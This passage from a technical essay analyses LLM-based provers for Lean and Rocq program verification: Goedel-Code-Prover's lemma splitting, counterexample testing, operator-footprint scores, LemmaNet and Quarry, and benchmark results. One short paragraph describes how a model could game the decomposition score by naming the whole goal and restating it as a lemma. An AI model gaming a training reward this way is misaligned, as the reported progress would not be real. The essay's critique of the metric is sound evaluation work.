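The fraction q also depends on how the sampler chooses its inputs. Plausible starts with small values and gradually increases their size. This quickly exposes mistakes about empty lists or zeros. However, no number in the ten example lists is larger than 16,329 in absolute value, so a lemma that fails only when a number exceeds the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion would probably pass tests on samples like these.

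### Rare preconditions and statements that cannot run

A restrictive precondition makes the problem worse. Only three of the ten example lists, [36], [-290] and [-643], satisfy the precondition of FindSingleNumber, and each has one element. Many false claims about the program hold on one-element lists. For example, the faulty shortcut that returned 2 for [2, 2, 1] relies on the claim that, under the precondition, the first number that does not appear again later occurs exactly once. This is true of every one-element list, so none of the three samples would show that the claim is false. A longer run may produce a list with the right pairs, but most of its samples will be useless.

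Suppose that the limit of 1,000 trials includes discarded samples, and that three in ten samples satisfy the precondition. Only about 300 samples then test the lemma. If the lemma is false on 1 in 1,000 valid inputs, there is a 74% chance that they include no counterexample.

Sometimes no sample satisfies the hypotheses. lean-ja's *plausible*, a page from a Japanese guide to Lean, demonstrates this with a statement about numbers a for which a ≠ a. No such number exists, so Plausible stops after 100 failures, prints a warning and treats the goal as if its proof ended in `sorry`. Li and colleagues' formula passes any lemma for which the search finds no counterexample, so as written it does not distinguish a lemma that passed 1,000 tests from one that the tactic could not test.

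A better sampler can build inputs that always satisfy the precondition. For FindSingleNumber, it could choose several different numbers, include one of them once and the others twice, and shuffle the list. Specimen, a companion library to Plausible, derives such generators automatically and counts discarded samples separately, so that users can see whether a statement passed real tests. However, it derives them from conditions written as inductive relations, which define valid objects by rules for building them. The precondition of FindSingleNumber is a calculation on a list of counts, so somebody would first have to rewrite it as an inductive relation.

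The order in which a tool handles the hypotheses matters too. To test a claim about a number x in a list, a tool can generate the list first and pick x from it. If it chooses x and the list separately, x will rarely be in the list. Mittelman, Goldstein and Lampropoulos (SPLASH 2026) presented a method that finds a good order automatically. In case studies in Rocq, it found bugs about as well as tests that experts wrote by hand, and sometimes better.

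Some statements cannot be tested by running them. Lean can count the copies of a number in a list, but it cannot search every integer for one with a given property. If Plausible has no procedure for testing a statement, it normally reports an error, though an option lets it accept the statement untested. Rejecting all such lemmas would lose some useful ones, while accepting them would let false ones through.

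A language model can instead look for a counterexample by reasoning. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Goedel-Code-Prover, trained a model to propose counterexamples in mathematics and prove in Lean that they work. To refute the claim that every x satisfying H also satisfies C, the model must find an x and prove that it satisfies H but not C. The paper created about 575,000 candidate training problems, each by removing a hypothesis from a known theorem, which often makes the theorem false. On three benchmarks, the trained model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest baseline's. The method could catch rare errors that random samples miss, but a failed search still leaves the lemma undecided, and calling a model takes more compute than running a thousand small tests.

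### How often proposals fail

Both checks reject a large share of the model's proposals. Li and colleagues report the following rates for VERINA, AlgoVeri and CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications:

| Benchmark | Iterations that fail proof reconstruction | Runs in which `quickcheck` refutes a lemma |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| AlgoVeri | 52.8% | 32.6% |
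| CLEVER | 44.9% | 31.8% |

An *iteration* is one attempt to split one goal. A *run* is a complete attempt at a problem, of up to 128 iterations. The researchers made 32 runs per problem and counted a run in the right-hand column if `quickcheck` refuted at least one of its lemmas.

Adding the two percentages therefore makes no sense; for VERINA, the sum would be more than 100%. The share of individual proposals with a refuted lemma may be much lower than the percentages in the right-hand column. For example, if each run tested 20 proposals and each proposal had an independent 3% chance of containing a refutable lemma, about 46% of runs would include at least one such lemma.

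Both columns only approximate how often the model proposes a bad decomposition. The left-hand figures may overstate the number of unsound decompositions, because proof reconstruction can fail on a small error in the Lean code even when the lemmas imply the theorem. The right-hand figures understate the number of runs with false lemmas, since some false lemmas pass the random tests. Li and colleagues also write that the system discards the whole run when a lemma is refuted, but in their description of the algorithm it discards only the proposed decomposition.

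### Finding lemmas by reading the source code

In a Lean task, the model can read the program and the theorem in the same file. Provers for C often have access to much less of the program. The verification tool Frama-C translates annotated code into verification conditions, and a proof agent may then work only from those conditions. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents LemmaNet, an agent that returns to the source code to find lemmas.

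One of their examples is a Linux kernel function that converts hexadecimal text to binary. It reads two characters in each pass through a loop, so its position in the text moves forward by two. One loop invariant is that this position never falls before the start of the text. This is obvious from the code, but Frama-C turns it into a long formula about memory addresses and integer ranges.

LemmaNet first prompts GPT-5.2 to write and prove its own short version of the claim. The model may have described the code wrongly, so this proof guarantees nothing about the real program. LemmaNet uses it only to find lemmas that might help prove Frama-C's formula. Two lemmas were enough here. The first states that if address p is at or before address q, both lie in the same block of memory. The second states that, within a block, moving q forward keeps it at or after p.

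Goedel-Code-Prover checks that lemmas are sufficient before it tries to prove them. LemmaNet prepares some lemmas in advance and proves each one in Rocq before giving it to the proof agent, so none of these lemmas is false. Zhao and colleagues prefer this to random testing because, they write, existing lemma discovery tools cannot construct counterexamples for more complex data types. But LemmaNet does not establish beforehand whether these lemmas will help, and the agent's proofs use only a small fraction of them. Most are also easy to prove, whereas Goedel-Code-Prover can propose a hard lemma and split it later.

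During a proof, LemmaNet can also revise a lemma that does not fit. In a proof about the Linux scheduler, the agent had the fact that an address was valid but needed the same fact about that address shifted by zero. An existing lemma did not apply, so the agent stated and proved a new one that did.

Zhao and colleagues tested LemmaNet on 941 verification conditions from C programs. It proved 364 of them, compared with 287 for AutoRocq, the agent on which they built it. Both used GPT-5.2 and had 10 minutes or 100 steps per condition, although LemmaNet also made extra model calls to prepare its lemmas. Without any prepared lemmas, LemmaNet still proved 328. Preparing lemmas from Frama-C's formulas alone, without analysing the source code, reduced that to 301.

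This advantage may not carry over fully to Lean. LemmaNet proved 78 conditions that none of the other tools could, and 69 of those proofs used its lemmas. In 61 of the 69, lemmas helped connect Frama-C's encoding with the meaning of the program. The gap between encoding and meaning is much smaller when the program is already written in Lean.

Extra lemmas can also hinder a proof. AutoRocq proved 25 conditions that LemmaNet did not. In 12 of these cases, the prepared lemmas conflicted with definitions already in the proof. In seven, the agent spent too many steps on new lemmas when an existing one would have worked. In the other six, the additional material led it to a different strategy that failed.

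## Estimating whether the lemmas are easier than the goal

A decomposition can pass both checks without making the goal any easier to prove. Suppose the model proposes a single lemma that restates the goal. The goal follows from it in one line, so proof reconstruction succeeds, and if the goal is true, no random test will refute the lemma. A less obvious failure is a split that puts one easy step in its own lemma and everything hard in another.

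The sure way to find out whether a lemma is easy is to prove it, but doing so for every proposal takes too long. Quarry, for example, may have eight proposals to choose from. If each contained four lemmas and CoqHammer spent its full 30 seconds on every lemma, the comparison would take 16 minutes, but Quarry has only ten minutes for the whole theorem. Goedel-Code-Prover and Quarry therefore estimate difficulty from the form of the statements. Goedel-Code-Prover counts operators, while Quarry uses a formula fitted to records of earlier proof attempts.

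### The operator footprint

The *operator footprint* of a goal G, written d(G), is the number of operators it contains. Li and colleagues wrote a Lean tactic, `operatorcount`, that counts them in the goal's syntax tree, the structure Lean builds when it parses a formula. The tactic counts logical operators, such as "and" and "for all", and program operators, such as addition, operations on bits, and the constructors that build lists and other data structures. It skips variables and type annotations.

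In the paper's example, a goal with a footprint of 18 is split into two lemmas with footprints of 7 and 8. Each lemma is smaller than the goal, but both must be proved. To compare this split with one into, say, six smaller lemmas, the system needs a single number for each set.

### From footprints to a score

The *decomposition score* has two factors. The first is validity, a product of yes/no checks:

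v = 1[L₁, …, Lₖ prove G] × 1[no counterexample to L₁] × … × 1[no counterexample to Lₖ].

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise, so one failed check makes v zero.

The second factor measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. It starts from a combined footprint D:

D = T · log( exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T) ).

Here log is the natural logarithm and T is a positive constant. The reduction r and the score S are then

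r = max(1 − D/d(G), 0) and S = r · v.

D behaves like a maximum with a surcharge for extra lemmas. If M is the largest of the k footprints, the sum inside the logarithm is at least exp(M/T), because it contains that term, and at most k · exp(M/T), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives

M ≤ D ≤ M + T · log k.

The upper limit applies when all the lemmas have the same footprint.

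For footprints of 7 and 8 and T = 1, the sum is exp(7) + exp(8), or about 4,078. Its logarithm is 8.31, so D = 8.31 and r = 1 − 8.31/18 = 0.54. With T = 5, D rises to 10.99 and r falls to 0.39. If the split passes the validity checks, its score equals r. Both values of T are illustrative because the paper does not state which value the system uses.

The formula is easier to understand if we assume that the effort needed to prove a goal grows exponentially with its footprint, in proportion to exp(d/T), much as the number of search paths grows with the length of a proof. The sum in the formula is then the effort needed to prove all the lemmas, and D is the footprint of a single goal that would take as much effort as all of them together. Each additional operator multiplies the effort by about 2.7 when T = 1 but by only 1.2 when T = 5, so the number of lemmas matters more relative to their size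 when T is larger.

The following table applies the formula to several ways of splitting a goal with footprint 18.

| Footprints of the lemmas | D (T = 1) | r (T = 1) | D (T = 5) | r (T = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 8.31 | 0.54 | 10.99 | 0.39 |
| one lemma of 18 (the goal restated) | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| one lemma of 17 | 17 | 0.06 | 17 | 0.06 |
| sixteen lemmas of 17 | 19.77 | 0 | 30.86 | 0 |
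| sixteen lemmas of 4 | 6.77 | 0.62 | 17.86 | 0.01 |

The restated goal scores zero, as it should. Sixteen lemmas of footprint 17 also score zero, although each is slightly simpler than the goal, because log 16 is 2.77, which pushes D above 18. Even three such lemmas would score zero at T = 1. If the formula used only the largest footprint, any number of these lemmas would score 0.06.

In the last row, sixteen tiny lemmas are better than the split into 7 and 8 at T = 1 but almost worthless at T = 5. According to the released model's Hugging Face page, *Goedel-Code-Prover-8B*, the prompt specifies "the smallest possible lemmas", each ideally about a single basic Lean function. That instruction would fit a small T much better than a large one.

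Real goals also seem to be far larger than the example. Li and colleagues report raw scores, which they describe as scores before normalisation, with lower values meaning simpler decompositions. After training, the average raw score was 185 on VERINA, 329 on CLEVER and 196 on AlgoVeri. They do not explain how these numbers relate to the 18 in the example. If the raw score is the combined footprint D, then a T of 1 makes the number of lemmas almost irrelevant. Even 32 lemmas, the most that the system keeps open at once, would add at most 3.5 to a footprint in the hundreds, so D would almost equal the footprint of the largest lemma.

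### Does a lower footprint predict a proof?

On VERINA, the system was much more likely to prove problems with lower raw scores. Li and colleagues measure this with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problem the system proved has a better (lower) score than a randomly chosen one it did not, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The raw score's AUROC was 0.903, so it ranked about nine in ten such pairs correctly. Problems in the training data showed the same pattern.

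This is a strong association, but it is measured across different problems, whereas a search has to choose between decompositions of the same goal. Suppose one goal has footprint 40 and its lemmas have a combined footprint of 30, while another has footprint 400 and its lemmas come to 200. The raw score is better for the first problem, but the normalised score S is better for the second, at 0.50 against 0.25. If the system usually proves problems like the first and fails on problems like the second, the raw score will have a high AUROC, but so might the size of the original goal before it is split. Comparing the result with the AUROC of d(G) alone would show how much the decomposition adds.

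Li and colleagues argue that the result supports ranking by S, because the raw score is S before normalisation. For any one goal, the two scores rank candidates in the same order, except that S gives zero to every candidate that fails to simplify the goal. But the experiment does not test whether that order is right. Their ablations do not test this either, because they swap the models that write and prove the lemmas but keep the score the same.

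It is also unclear how much ranking the system does. On their project page, Li and colleagues write that the model generates several candidates in parallel and expands the one with the best score. The algorithm in the paper instead takes one proposal at a time and keeps it if it passes the validity checks. The score also serves as a training reward, where its quality matters just as much.

As a further test, Li and colleagues calculated r for 32 theorems with human-written lemmas, 22 from the Lean computer science library CSLib and ten from Mathlib.

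| Type of theorem | Theorems | Positive reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Program correctness | 14 | 9 |
| Type safety | 3 | 0 |
| Structural and categorical results | 5 | 0 |
| Pure mathematics | 10 | 0 |

Among the program-correctness theorems, the one stating that merge sort returns a sorted list had a reduction of 0.50. A theorem about the one-time pad, an encryption method, reached 0.87. The other 18 theorems, including Lagrange's theorem and the infinite Ramsey theorem, scored zero.

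Li and colleagues see this as confirmation that the score suits the kind of theorem they designed it for. A program's postcondition often unfolds into many operators, and a useful lemma isolates one simple part of it. In mathematics, a useful lemma may be as long as the theorem. The explanation is reasonable, but five of the 14 program-correctness theorems also scored zero. All of these decompositions led to finished proofs, so every zero would have meant rejecting a split that worked. Because r cannot fall below zero, such a split would also get the same score as one that made the goal ten times larger.

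### What an operator count misses

The statement of `FindSingleNumber_spec` contains little besides the names `postcond` and `FindSingleNumber`. Its footprint would be tiny if measured on the statement as written, and almost any lemma would look harder than the theorem. The footprint is only useful if Lean first replaces `postcond` with its definition, as Li and colleagues' remark about unfolding suggests it does.

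Unfolding definitions once can still miss how hard a claim is to prove. The claim that f(n) = 0 for every n has the same short form whether f just returns 0 or runs a complicated recursion that always ends at 0. Replacing f with its definition would help in the first case, but in the second the definition contains f again, and its length is a poor guide to how hard the induction will be. Li and colleagues list "syntactic operator counting" among the limitations of their work and leave measures based on meaning to future research.

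If the tactic did not unfold definitions, a model could also get a high score without making progress by defining a new name for the whole goal and proposing a lemma that states the named claim holds. Prompting for only lemmas and the main theorem makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

In the finished proof of FindSingleNumber, the system used `single_unique` to prove `others_twice`, although `single_unique` is much harder to prove. A count that covers only the conclusions would still show a reduction in this step, since a = b is simpler than "x occurs twice". A count that includes hypotheses would probably show none, since `single_unique` has four hypotheses apart from the precondition and `others_twice` has three.

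Counting can also discourage proving something more general than the goal requires, which is standard in proofs by induction. If `scan_finds_single` covered only the complete list, it would need one fewer "for all" and have a slightly lower footprint, but its induction would fail. Counting can also overstate difficulty, because a long conjunction of simple inequalities has a large footprint even when the tactic `omega` can prove all of it at once.

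### Quarry's generate, rank and solve loop

Zhang and colleagues estimate how hard a lemma will be for the tools that have to prove it, above all CoqHammer. The estimate is one part of a recursive procedure, which Quarry applies first to the theorem and then to every lemma:

1. CoqHammer tries to prove the goal directly, for up to 30 seconds. If it succeeds, Quarry moves on to the next goal.
2. *Generate.* Otherwise, the language model proposes up to eight decompositions. Quarry discards any decomposition that fails its check in Rocq or lists the goal itself as a lemma.
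3. *Rank.* A difficulty model gives every lemma a number, and each decomposition receives the number of its hardest lemma.
4. *Solve.* Quarry takes the decomposition with the lowest number and starts again at step 1 with each of its lemmas. When it has proved them all, it runs the proof of the original goal.

By default, Quarry tries only one decomposition per goal. If it cannot prove one of the lemmas, it abandons the goal without trying the other candidates, so a bad choice at step 3 is final. The search can go five levels deep and use up to 60 requests to the language model. Quarry also records the lemmas it has proved and reuses them when they come up again.

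The difficulty model is a weighted sum of 28 measurements, or *features*, plus a constant:

d(L) = w₁f₁(L) + … + w₂₈f₂₈(L) + b.

Quarry takes 19 of these measurements on the proof state left by Rocq's `repeat intro` command, which moves variables and hypotheses out of the statement and into the list of available facts, where CoqHammer will find them. For the lemma that the highest degree is at least the degree of any given node, the remaining target is just the inequality, and the node's degree becomes a hypothesis. The 19 measurements include the length of the target, the number and length of the hypotheses, and the number of logical connectives and comparisons. One counts the keywords `match`, `fix` and `let`, which signal case distinctions, recursion and local definitions. The other nine measurements count similar things in the lemma as originally written.

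Zhang and colleagues chose these features because a lemma can be hard in two ways. A short equation may involve a deeply nested program, and a claim about a trivial program may have a complicated logical form. After training, the sizes of the target and the hypothesis list had large positive weights, so longer proof states count as harder.

To find the weights, Zhang and colleagues recorded Quarry's attempts on 200 goals from CoqGym, a collection of open-source Rocq projects. For these recordings the system tried every candidate decomposition, even after one had succeeded. Each goal with both successes and failures then supplies pairs for training. If s⁺ is the difficulty of the decomposition that succeeded and s⁻ that of the one that failed, a pair adds

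max(0, μ − (s⁻ − s⁺))²

to the error. A pair adds nothing once the failed decomposition scores higher by at least the margin μ. The training procedure looks for weights that keep the total error small, with a penalty for large weights. These pairs come from the same goal, so they match the choice that Quarry faces during a search. The AUROC on VERINA lacks this property.

The graph lemma `max_deg_remove_node`, which neither GPT-5.2 nor CoqHammer could prove directly, shows the loop at work. Quarry selects a decomposition with these four lemmas:

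| Lemma | Difficulty | How Quarry proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a node cannot raise the highest degree. | 0.12 | CoqHammer, directly |
| Removing x leaves the degree of v unchanged if no edge joins them. | 0.38 | one further lemma, about the size of sets |
| The highest degree is at least the degree of any node. | 0.51 | two further lemmas, about the maximum of a list |
| The neighbours of a node after a removal can be described by its original neighbours. | 0.34 | further reasoning about looking up entries in a map |

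The decomposition scored 0.51, the difficulty of its hardest lemma. Another decomposition scored 0.89 because one of its lemmas needed a complex induction that CoqHammer could not do. The finished tree has 12 nodes and is three levels deep. In the proof of the goal, the first lemma shows that the new highest degree is at most n, and the second and third together show that it is at least n.

This final proof does not use the fourth lemma, but Quarry still has to prove it because Quarry requires a proof of every lemma in a decomposition. Goedel-Code-Prover requires a proof to use every lemma, so it would have rejected this split even though the split led to a complete proof.

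### How much ranking contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested Quarry on three sets of theorems. CoqGym100 is a sample from varied Rocq projects that supplied no training goals. Wigderson100 comes from the graph-colouring project. TransBench58 has 58 problems that the researchers translated from Rust and the verifier Verus, including harder specifications such as sorting invariants. Every system had ten minutes per theorem, and those that needed a language model used GPT-5.2. The strongest competing system was PALM, which retrieves relevant lemmas, writes a whole proof and then tries to repair it.

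| Share of theorems proved | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM | 48% | 39% | 3% |
| Cobblestone | 38% | 35% | 2% |
| Quarry, one proposal per goal | 38% | 35% | 7% |
| Quarry, eight proposals, no ranking | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Quarry, eight proposals, ranked | 55% | 52% | 16% |

Quarry leads PALM by 7 to 13 percentage points. On TransBench58, Quarry proved nine theorems and PALM proved two, a difference of about 12 points before rounding. The time limit hurts Cobblestone in particular, because its repeated repairs are slow. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Quarry's CoqHammer with Cobblestone and allowed 20 minutes, the combined system proved 126 of the 258 theorems, compared with 116 for the standard version.

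Most of the benefit of asking for eight proposals comes from having more proposals rather than from ranking them. On CoqGym100, going from one proposal to eight without ranking raised the success rate by 13 points, presumably because a goal was more likely to have at least one valid decomposition. Ranking the proposals added another four points. On Wigderson100, the corresponding gains were 14 and three points.

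The main results come from single runs, so some of this small gain may be luck. In three repeated runs with a cheaper model, MiniMax-M2.5, the success rates had standard deviations of up to 1.5 points. Still, ranking helped on all three sets, and on the first two it also reduced the number of requests to the language model. Removing CoqHammer had a much larger effect, lowering Quarry's success rate from 55% to 41% on CoqGym100 and from 52% to 23% on Wigderson100.

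Zhang and colleagues compared ranking methods by reordering the recorded candidates and working out what result each ranking would have given. They did not ask the model for new candidates, so random variation in generation did not affect the comparison. Scoring a decomposition by its hardest lemma gave the best results on all three sets. Summing the difficulties was one or two points worse. Averaging them gave 50%, 49% and 10%, no better than no ranking, because several easy lemmas can keep the average low even when another lemma is impossible. That favours a formula like Goedel-Code-Prover's with a small T, in which the largest footprint dominates.

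The comparison of features is less encouraging for operator counts. With only the nine features of the written statement, Quarry proved 49%, 51% and 9% on the three sets, which is worse than no ranking on two of them. With only the 19 features of the proof state, it proved 54%, 50% and 14%. The nine statement features resemble an operator footprint because they include counts of quantifiers, connectives and comparisons. But Quarry counts symbols in the text of a Rocq lemma, while `operatorcount` works on Lean's syntax tree, and Goedel-Code-Prover's lemmas go to a language model instead of CoqHammer. The result is a reason to test the footprint the same way, by ranking several decompositions of each goal, trying them all, and checking whether the order beats chance.

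### A fixed count or a learned estimate

Quarry's difficulty score predicts whether the available tools can prove a lemma, regardless of how hard the original goal was, whereas the reduction r is relative to that goal. Halving a goal of footprint 400 gives an r of about 0.5, even if the remaining lemmas are far too hard for the prover, and a harmless split of an already easy goal may give an r of zero. A relative measure suits Goedel-Code-Prover, which can split the same problem for up to 128 rounds and needs a way to measure progress. Quarry rarely has to split so often. Its successful proofs used 1.7 lemmas on average, and CoqHammer or another direct proof settled 69% of those lemmas without a further split.

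A relative measure also catches circular proposals more reliably. Quarry rejects a lemma that is identical to the goal, but a copy with two conditions swapped could pass this check. The copy would have the same footprint as the goal, so its reduction would be zero.

The operator count needs no records of earlier attempts and uses the same rule for every prover. Quarry's weights reflect the strengths and time limits of the tools that produced its training data, so a different prover might need new ones. However, the weights can account for some symbols mattering more than others, whereas the operator count treats all operators equally. Zhang and colleagues see a further advantage in generality and write that Goedel-Code-Prover's scoring works only for executable code that can be tested. That is true of its counterexample search, but counting operators does not require running anything.

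Quarry still has the problem of hidden definitions. Zhang and colleagues chose not to unfold definitions recursively, to keep the ranking fast, and acknowledge that the model can therefore miss difficulty hidden behind an opaque name. Quarry also offers little help with proofs that consist of one long chain of rewriting steps, which may have no good place to split.

Neither estimate takes into account the results of earlier proof attempts in the same search. A lemma with footprint 7 still has footprint 7 after a hundred failed attempts to prove it, and when all eight of Quarry's candidates fail for the same reason, the system cannot use that reason to request a better candidate.

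## The search from first goal to finished proof

Goedel-Code-Prover uses these checks and footprints in a two-stage search. It first splits the theorem into lemmas. In the second stage, *completion*, the model proves the lemmas that remain after splitting. Each problem has a time limit of 30 minutes.

In the first stage the program keeps a set of *open goals*, the statements that still need a proof. At the start the set contains only the theorem. The program then repeats these steps:

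1. Select the open goal with the largest operator footprint.
2. Ask the model to propose lemmas and to prove the selected goal from them.
3. Compile the result in Lean and test each lemma with `quickcheck`. If either check fails, discard the proposal and return to step 1.
4. If the new lemmas would bring the number of open goals above 32, stop splitting. Otherwise replace the selected goal with its lemmas and return to step 1.

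This stage ends after 128 iterations at the latest, and rejected proposals use up iterations too.

Completion works on the goals that are still open. In each round, the model receives the Lean file and the state of a goal, and returns edits to the proof. It may not change the statement of the lemma or the imported libraries. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the error messages and revises it, for up to 128 rounds per lemma. The run succeeds only when Lean accepts a proof of every lemma.

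`quickcheck` also tests the original theorem. If it finds a counterexample, the model uses it to write a disproof.

### Five iterations on FindSingleNumber

The table shows a possible run on FindSingleNumber. The footprints 18, 8 and 7 come from the example in the previous section. The other footprints and the two failures are illustrative.

| Iteration | Selected goal | Outcome | Open goals afterwards |
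|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the theorem (18) | Two lemmas pass both checks. | `others_twice` (8), `result_once` (7) |
| 2 | `others_twice` (8) | The proof from the lemmas does not compile. | unchanged |
| 3 | `others_twice` (8) | One lemma passes. | `result_once` (7), `single_unique` (6) |
| 4 | `result_once` (7) | `quickcheck` refutes `nonempty_has_single` with the list [1, 1]. | unchanged |
| 5 | `result_once` (7) | Three lemmas pass. | `single_unique` (6), `scan_finds_single` (5), `single_exists` (4), `filter_count` (3) |

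The four open goals are the leaves of the published proof tree. The model has already written proofs of `result_once` and `others_twice` from these leaves, and of the theorem from those two, so the theorem is proved once Lean accepts proofs of all four leaves.

In one possible completion of `scan_finds_single`, the model starts an induction on the part of the list still to scan. The empty case is easy because an empty list cannot contain the number that the lemma assumes. In the other case, the model immediately applies the induction hypothesis, and Lean reports a remaining goal for when the next number in the list is itself the one that occurs once. The model adds a case distinction, and Lean accepts the proof.

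The published pseudocode does not make the program stop after iteration 5. The program would next select `single_unique` and try to split it. Li and colleagues write on their project page that splitting continues "until each sub-lemma is tractable", but they do not explain how the program determines whether a lemma is tractable. Either the program rejected every later proposal for FindSingleNumber, or it has a stopping rule that the pseudocode omits.

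### Where the search can fail

A run fails if any leaf is left unproved. Suppose a run has ten leaves and completion has an independent 95% chance of proving each one. The run then succeeds about 60% of the time. Even at 99% per leaf, about one run in ten fails. If only one leaf fails, the pseudocode still can't pass the nine finished proofs to another run, which starts again from the theorem.

A bad split is hard to undo, because the program never goes back from completion to decomposition. If `quickcheck` misses a false lemma, the model can spend all 128 rounds trying to prove it. The error messages may make it obvious that the lemma needs another hypothesis, but the model is allowed to edit only the proof.

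A true lemma in an awkward form is less of a problem. If the model had stated `scan_finds_single` only for the complete list, it could still have proved the more general claim inside the proof. The published proof of `single_unique` establishes two auxiliary facts this way. However, the model then has to find the missing claim while repairing a proof, and the claim does not go through the first stage's checks.

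When the program rejects a proposal, the selected goal's footprint stays the same, so under the selection rule the program selects that goal again. A large goal that the model cannot split may therefore use up all the remaining iterations, while other goals that would have been easy to split go to completion without being split.

The limit of 32 open goals can have a similar effect. Suppose 31 goals are open and the model finds a good way to split the largest into three. That would make 33, so the program stops, and the largest goal goes to completion undivided. A program could avoid this by first trying to prove a few of the small goals to make room.

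### The missing ranking step

Step 3 checks whether a proposal is valid but not whether it makes the goal easier. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could therefore replace a goal with a restatement of the same goal, which is the kind of circular split the decomposition score was designed to catch.

Ranking several candidates by score, as the project page describes, would solve most of this problem. But Li and colleagues do not say how many candidates the model generates for each goal, and although they call the score the ranking criterion, their pseudocode never compares two candidates. One version of the pseudocode also selects the "highest-scoring goal" instead of the one with the largest footprint, which may be left over from an earlier design.

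The written descriptions do not settle whether each iteration generates one candidate or several in parallel, which affects both the number of model calls in a run and the quality of its results. On VERINA, 59.4% of iterations fail proof reconstruction. If each of those iterations had one candidate, and failures were independent, then four parallel candidates would give an 88% chance that at least one passes, compared with 41% for a single candidate, but would require four times as many model calls per iteration. The released model's Hugging Face page links to a public code repository, where readers can look for the procedure the released system follows.

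### The three benchmarks

VERINA has 189 problems, 108 basic and 81 advanced. Ye and colleagues translated the basic ones from existing Dafny programs, 49 by hand and 59 with OpenAI's o3-mini, whose output they inspected and corrected. The advanced ones come from students on a course in theorem proving and program verification, many of whom adapted tasks from programming sites such as LeetCode. The programs are short, with a median of nine lines and a maximum of 38. The specifications have a median of four lines and a maximum of 62.

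These small programs were hard to verify when the benchmark appeared in 2025. The best model that Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems in one attempt but a valid proof for only 3.6%. With up to 64 rounds of revision based on Lean's error messages, the proof rate reached 22.2%.

CLEVER has 161 problems and a stricter test than the one used for Goedel-Code-Prover. In *CLEVER* (2025), a model first has to turn a description in ordinary language into a Lean specification and prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification. It then has to write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. The strongest models of the time completed both parts for at most one problem. The benchmark's designers also tried to exclude reference specifications that give away the program's logic or that a trivial program could satisfy, two faults that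 *CLEVER* attributes to earlier benchmarks.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, including heaps, shortest paths in graphs and Gaussian elimination, with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The proofs are often difficult because they must establish a property of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a search tree that stays balanced by following rules about the colours of its nodes. It is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the entries in order, but much harder to prove that insertion is correct, because every path from the root down must still contain the same number of black nodes afterwards.

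Goedel-Code-Prover attempted only the proof part of each benchmark, so its results are not comparable with the single solved problem on CLEVER.

### Results in March 2026

Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of the 427 problems, but agents have since surpassed that result. Li and colleagues published the figures in the table in March 2026, except for the last row, which is derived from the other rows.

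| | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 189 | 161 | 77 | 427 |
| Proved | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 23 | 10 | 14 | 47 |
| Neither proved nor refuted | 36 | 64 | 15 | 115 |

The best of the other systems, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8% overall. The strongest general model, GPT-5.3-Codex, proved 18.5%.

The 47 refuted problems limit the success rate, because no prover can prove a false theorem. Goedel-Code-Prover proved about 70% of the other 380, and 78% of those from VERINA. The refutations are also useful, since they expose a mistake in either the program or the specification. Of the 238 programs that GPT-5.2 wrote for CLEVER and AlgoVeri, 24 were in the refuted problems, although the researchers had checked them by hand.

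The proofs are long for such small programs. On VERINA, a successful proof has 17 lemmas and 167 lines on average, and the longest has 680 lines. The averages are 12 lemmas and 138 lines on CLEVER, and 8 lemmas and 130 lines on AlgoVeri. They cover only the problems that the system proved, which may explain why AlgoVeri's textbook algorithms have the shortest proofs. The standard deviation of the lemma count on AlgoVeri is 11, larger than the average, so many of its proofs must have needed very few lemmas while a few needed a great many.

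### How much computing each system used

Li and colleagues did not give the systems equal amounts of computation. The other systems had 128 attempts per problem. Each attempt was a separate proof or, for BFS-Prover-V2, a separate search, and the models that wrote whole proofs could not revise them. Goedel-Code-Prover had 32 runs per problem. Each run could use up to 128 model calls to split the theorem and up to 128 more for each of 32 lemmas, for a maximum of 4,224 calls per run and about 135,000 across all 32 runs.

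Actual use was probably far lower. If both stages used all 128 rounds one after the other, the 30-minute limit would leave about seven seconds per round, and a single Lean check is allowed up to 300 seconds. Many of the calls also ask for a short edit instead of a complete proof. Goedel-Code-Prover also needs less computation per token because it has 8 billion parameters, while the rival provers have between 32 and 671 billion. The published results don't include token counts or processor time, so they don't show which system used less computation per proof.

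On the project page, Li and colleagues argue that the difference in computing does not fully explain the gap, because two rival provers' success rates levelled off well before 1,024 attempts. That is good evidence that more attempts of the same kind would not have closed the gap, but it does not show how the rivals would have done with error messages and a chance to revise. The early VERINA results suggest that revision could matter a great deal, since it raised the proof rate from 3.6% to 22.2% without splitting proofs into lemmas.

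### Swapping the parts

Because the two stages exchange only Lean files, the researchers could use a different model for each. They tested several combinations on VERINA:

| Model that splits the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| none | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
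| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |
| none | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% |

In the rows without splitting, the model writes a whole proof. The paper reports both 19.6% and 26.4% for Gemini-3-Flash on this task and does not explain the difference. With either figure, the change from whole proofs to hierarchical search is by far the largest in the table.

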